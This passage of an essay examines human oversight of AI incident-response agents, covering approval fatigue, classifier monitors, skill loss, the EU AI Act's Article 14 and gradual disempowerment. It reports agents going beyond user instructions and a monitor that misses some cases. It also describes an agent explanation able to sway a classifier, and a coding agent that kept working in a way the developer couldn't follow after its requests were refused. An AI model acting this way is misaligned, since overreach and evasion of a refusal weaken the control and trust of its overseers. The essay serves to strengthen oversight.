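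An engineer who reads the agent's explanation may also find a bad repair more convincing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's actions using the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The developers removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. In testing, a version that included the explanations and tool results was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's instructions.

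The approver in the shop is in the opposite position, because the request is mostly the agent's argument for its own repair. A second program that sees only the proposed commands and the company's rules could provide a useful independent check, but it couldn't replace the engineer. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

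Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that people become stricter when they are asked for approval less often. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task.

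| How the assistant got permission | Average requests per person | Overreaching actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model referred some actions to the person | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

People in the last group could set each of four kinds of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The 67% approval rate partly reflects who was asked, because people who had chosen "never" didn't get a request. But the whole group blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything.

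The split policy is also a rule set in advance, and it requires the agent to ask before every repair. Yan's results suggest such a rule may postpone the decision without making it stricter. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so asking engineers whether they feel in charge isn't a reliable way for a company to tell whether they are.

Professional developers report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 developers and surveyed 115 about coding agents. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which would include most repairs.

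Time pressure made some of the developers less careful. One told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." An approver is under the same pressure when a hold is causing heavy losses.

Some people turn off approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had auto-approved the agent's actions. In 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

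People can approve fewer actions and still supervise an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of the agent's steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to about 9%. They seem to switch from checking each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. This works well for code that a developer can discard, but a repair may corrupt customer records before anyone can interrupt it.

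None of these studies involved incident responders. On-call engineers might be more careful, because they deal with the consequences, or less careful at three in the morning. The closest evidence comes from the data-centre technicians, who sometimes ignored the software's repair advice and succeeded less often when they did. Being in charge therefore requires the skill to judge which proposals to refuse.

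### Skills that engineers may lose

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave people to handle whatever the automation can't. Operators who rarely do the task by hand get worse at it, but they need more skill than before when they take over, because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

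Engineers can quickly lose practice when agents handle most incidents. In a hypothetical team, eight engineers share 200 incidents a year, so each handles 25. If agents then handle 90% of the incidents alone, each engineer handles two or three a year, probably the hardest ones. A new engineer would need about ten years to handle as many incidents as a predecessor did in one.

Google takes nearly the opposite position and argues that preserving manual skills artificially is counterproductive. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to become architects of AI safety, who set limits for agents, check the data used to evaluate them and govern their behaviour. In software development, they expect that reviewers will tire of checking AI-written code line by line and start rubber-stamping it, so they want engineers to review designs and policies instead.

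Google is probably right about some skills. An engineer doesn't need to remember the exact command for draining a zone, just as a pilot doesn't need to know how to build an engine. Rehearsing commands also leaves engineers less time to improve the limits that stop agents from doing damage.

The argument is weaker for diagnosis. Google's evaluation depends on human experts who can tell which mitigation was right for a past incident, and on records of how engineers investigated. If agents handle most incidents, more of those records will be of agents' work, and fewer people will have the experience to correct them. Google's "Red Button" has a similar problem, because engineers would press it during a catastrophic outage, when they most need to understand the system themselves.

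The split policy keeps people involved in repairs, but approving a repair gives much less practice than finding one. There seem to be no published studies of whether on-call engineers lose skills when agents take over, so both positions rest on argument and on evidence from other kinds of work. Bainbridge suggested regular periods of hands-on control, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. Staging faults in a test system would be a fairly cheap precaution for the shop.

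### Incident response as team work

Engineers could lose more than individual skill. Lorin Hochstein argues in *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (Surfing Complexity) that incident response is a team activity because each engineer knows only part of the system. The people who run an overloaded database can see that the queries have changed, but they may have to ask another team why. Responders therefore have to maintain "common ground", a shared, current understanding of what is happening, what people have tried and who is investigating what.

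Hochstein thinks products like Azure SRE Agent help with diagnosis and mitigation but do little of this coordination. An agent can summarise an incident for somebody who has just joined, but the summary soon goes out of date. An effective coordinator would have to notice when two people understand the situation differently and tell them before they act. This is an experienced engineer's opinion, and he says he may have missed products that do this kind of coordination.

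Unapproved holds make common ground harder to maintain. Suppose the shop's agent drains the first zone while a database engineer, who doesn't know about the incident, starts planned maintenance in the second. The third zone now has to carry almost all the load. If the agent had asked for approval, at least one person would have known about the drain and might have warned the others. A message to every team when a hold starts, changes or ends would provide much of that benefit without the wait.

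Teams also protect against fixation, in which a responder keeps pursuing an explanation that isn't leading anywhere. Another engineer can ask how anyone knows that the cause isn't something else. Hochstein expects that single agents will never fully escape fixation, and agents in the SREGym experiments tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly. Under the split policy, a lone approver who reads only the agent's evidence may share its fixation. For a risky repair, the shop could ask somebody who hasn't read the agent's diagnosis to look at the raw measurements.

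### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which deals mainly with weapons and driverless cars. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that people can trace an outcome to at least one human who is involved in designing or operating the system, understands what it can do, and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

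Tracking doesn't require somebody to approve every action. The shop's managers would accept slower pages to keep taking orders, but they wouldn't accept an overload in every zone. An agent that checks spare capacity before draining a zone responds to those reasons even while everyone is asleep, whereas one that drains a zone just because this clears the alert does not. An engineer who approves a repair without reading it adds nothing to tracking, because the same repair would go ahead whatever the company's reasons were.

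Tracing requires more than a record of who approved an action. Suppose the engineer approves the new payment setting, and it charges 300 customers twice. Elastic recommends recording who approved an action, when, and on what evidence, and the shop's record would name the engineer. But if the engineer had never worked on payments and had ten minutes to decide, the record would identify someone to blame without showing that anyone understood the risk.

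Nobody approved the drain, so responsibility for its effects has to rest with whoever gave the agent permission to drain zones. The company should name that person before an incident, because otherwise responsibility may fall to the on-call engineer who took over the hold.

Tracing can't require complete understanding, since no single person has that for a large system. A reasonable standard might be that the approver can explain what the repair changes, what would show that it had failed, and how to reverse it. An approver who can't explain these things should be able to refuse the repair without proving that the agent is wrong.

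### The EU's rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Several of the article's requirements would be difficult for an operations agent to meet.

| What Article 14 requires people to be able to do | What this would mean in the shop |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The engineer knows which faults the agent often misdiagnoses |
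| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | The company checks whether engineers approve bad repairs |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | The engineer can refuse the repair and lift the drain |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | The engineer can stop the agent without leaving the shop short of capacity |

The last requirement shows a weakness in any stop button, because stopping an agent does not undo its holds. Pausing the shop's agent at 14:15 would prevent further actions, but the release would stay frozen and the zone drained. If the agent was due to lift the drain before the evening peak, stopping it could cause an overload. The button would have to show every open hold and let the engineer keep or lift each one.

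Article 14 doesn't yet apply to systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for these systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

An agent for an ordinary online shop would almost certainly fall outside Annex III even then. The list covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and utilities such as water and electricity. A cloud provider's agent is a closer case, but the Act's introduction gives fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component, and an agent that freezes software releases seems fairly different from that. An agent that controls cooling or power in a data centre would more plausibly qualify. Article 14 therefore probably won't bind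 most companies, but it is still a useful checklist for them.

### Is the power to stop a power to govern?

Defenders of the split policy could say that an agent limited to holds isn't in charge of anything. Stock exchange software automatically suspends trading when prices fall too far, but people decide what to do next, so few would say the software runs the economy. Similarly, the shop's agent can freeze a release but can't choose what the engineers build, and a manager can overrule the agent or switch it off.

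But a freeze also blocks human decisions. Suppose the shop's managers decide to launch a refund feature on Friday, and the agent freezes releases on Thursday night because of an unrelated alert. The feature doesn't launch, even though the managers still want it to. If this happens often, people start planning around the agent. If a company releases software eight hours a day and the agent freezes releases for an average of three of those hours, it blocks releases for more than a third of the working day.

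Two differences make the comparison with stock exchanges less reassuring. An exchange publishes which price falls trigger a suspension and how long the suspension will last, while the agent uses its own judgement. People also know how to restart trading, whereas engineers who want to lift a freeze may depend on the agent's evidence that lifting it is safe.

The defenders' argument that stopping things isn't governing also weakens the human side of the split policy. The approver's main power is to refuse repairs, which is also only a power to stop, so by the same reasoning a person who can only refuse isn't governing either. The agent decides when to act, which fault to pursue and which repair to propose. Salerno and colleagues describe a case in which a developer refused several requests from a coding agent, and the agent stopped asking but carried on in a way the developer couldn't follow.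 The agent may not have broken any rule, but refusing single actions hadn't let the developer rule out the whole approach.

An agent that can hold a system without approval gains control over what happens next if people can't easily lift the hold, or if they can choose only between the hold and the agent's preferred repair. A company can avoid much of this by letting any on-call engineer lift a hold without the agent's agreement, after a warning about the likely effect. Engineers should also be able to start their own repairs. These rights carry a risk, as Google found when a team resumed the faulty speaker release, but without them human control depends largely on what the agent proposes.

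*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a much broader version of this argument. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces that contribution, people could lose influence over these institutions without any AI seizing power. The paper is theoretical and concerns whole societies, so a frozen release at one shop is very weak evidence for it. But the mechanism could also operate on a small scale. Engineers who can no longer run the shop without the agent would be reluctant to switch it off, even though they still have the right to.

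### Measuring human authority

A company can check whether its engineers are still in charge, but the simplest figures, such as the refusal rate, are easy to misread. If engineers refuse 3% of proposed repairs and 3% are bad, they may be making perfect decisions. If 20% are bad, engineers with the same refusal rate are catching at most 15% of the bad ones. This matters because Microsoft treats a consistently high approval rate as a reason to remove the approval step.

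The shop could find out more by planting bad repairs that can't run, as in Anthropic's experiment. Ten would distinguish a team that catches 80% of them from one that catches 14%. If five or more catches indicates the better team, each team would be misclassified less than 1% of the time. The shop should plant them during quiet periods or drills, because a fake request in a real outage would waste time. Engineers who expect a test may also read more carefully than usual, so the result would probably overstate how many bad repairs they normally catch.

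**The time spent on each approval** shows whether the engineer could have read the request. Nobody can check a forty-line change and its evidence in eight seconds. The company should measure from when the engineer opens the request, and separately record how long the request waited in the queue. Long waits suggest that there are too few approvers, as with Waymo's overloaded staff, while very short reading times suggest that the approvers have stopped checking. A long reading time doesn't prove that the engineer checked carefully, since they may have been doing something else while the request was open.

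**The share of holds that people lift or change** shows whether they can still overrule the agent. If engineers never end a hold early, the holds may all be sensible, or nobody may be looking at them. A reviewer could sample the holds that stayed in place and judge how many engineers should have lifted. If that number grows with the backlog of open holds, the agent's temporary decisions are becoming permanent by default.

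**Repairs without the agent** give the most direct evidence of skill. Every few months, each engineer could try to repair a staged fault with the agent switched off, and the company could record whether the repair worked and how long it took. Some drills should involve several teams, to test whether they can reach a shared understanding of the incident. Others should begin with a hold already in place, so that engineers practise deciding whether to keep it. If engineers take longer each year or can no longer complete the repairs, the company should give them more real incidents to handle before it relies on their approval.
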